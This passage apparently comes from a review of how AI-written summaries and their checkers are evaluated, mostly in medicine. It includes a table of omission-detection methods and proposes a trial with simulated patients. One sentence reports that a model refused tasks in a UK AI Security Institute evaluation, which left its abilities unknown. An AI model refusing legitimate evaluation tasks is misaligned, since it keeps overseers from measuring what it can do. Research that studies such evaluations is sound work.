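| Omission of an unexpected fact | A person reads the source before seeing the summary | A program such as OmitEHR | Reading is slow, and the program's miss rate is unknown |
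| Rare event in a large set of records | Targeted search, tested with planted cases | Random sample of unflagged records | Planted cases may be too easy |

Nearly all this evidence concerns the quality of summaries or the accuracy of checkers, and none of the rows includes evidence that checking leads to better decisions. Verma and colleagues came closest in medicine, but their physicians answered questions about a chart and didn't decide on treatment. Lin and colleagues showed that clinicians agreed with many of the flagged omissions, but didn't show that a doctor who saw the flags would correct the summary or treat the patient differently. About four in ten of the flags were confirmed by neither clinician, and doctors who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the flags. The refusals that the UK AI Security Institute found did change a conclusion, because the institute could no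 longer say whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused. But this is only one case, and the institute didn't compare it with decisions made without the check.

In a suitable experiment, doctors would treat simulated patients using AI-written summaries, some of which lack a decisive fact such as the sodium result. Half the doctors would also see a list of possible omissions, and the researchers would count how many patients in each group got the right treatment. The list could improve treatment less than its accuracy suggests, because doctors may learn of a finding and still not act on it, as in many of the Houston calls.
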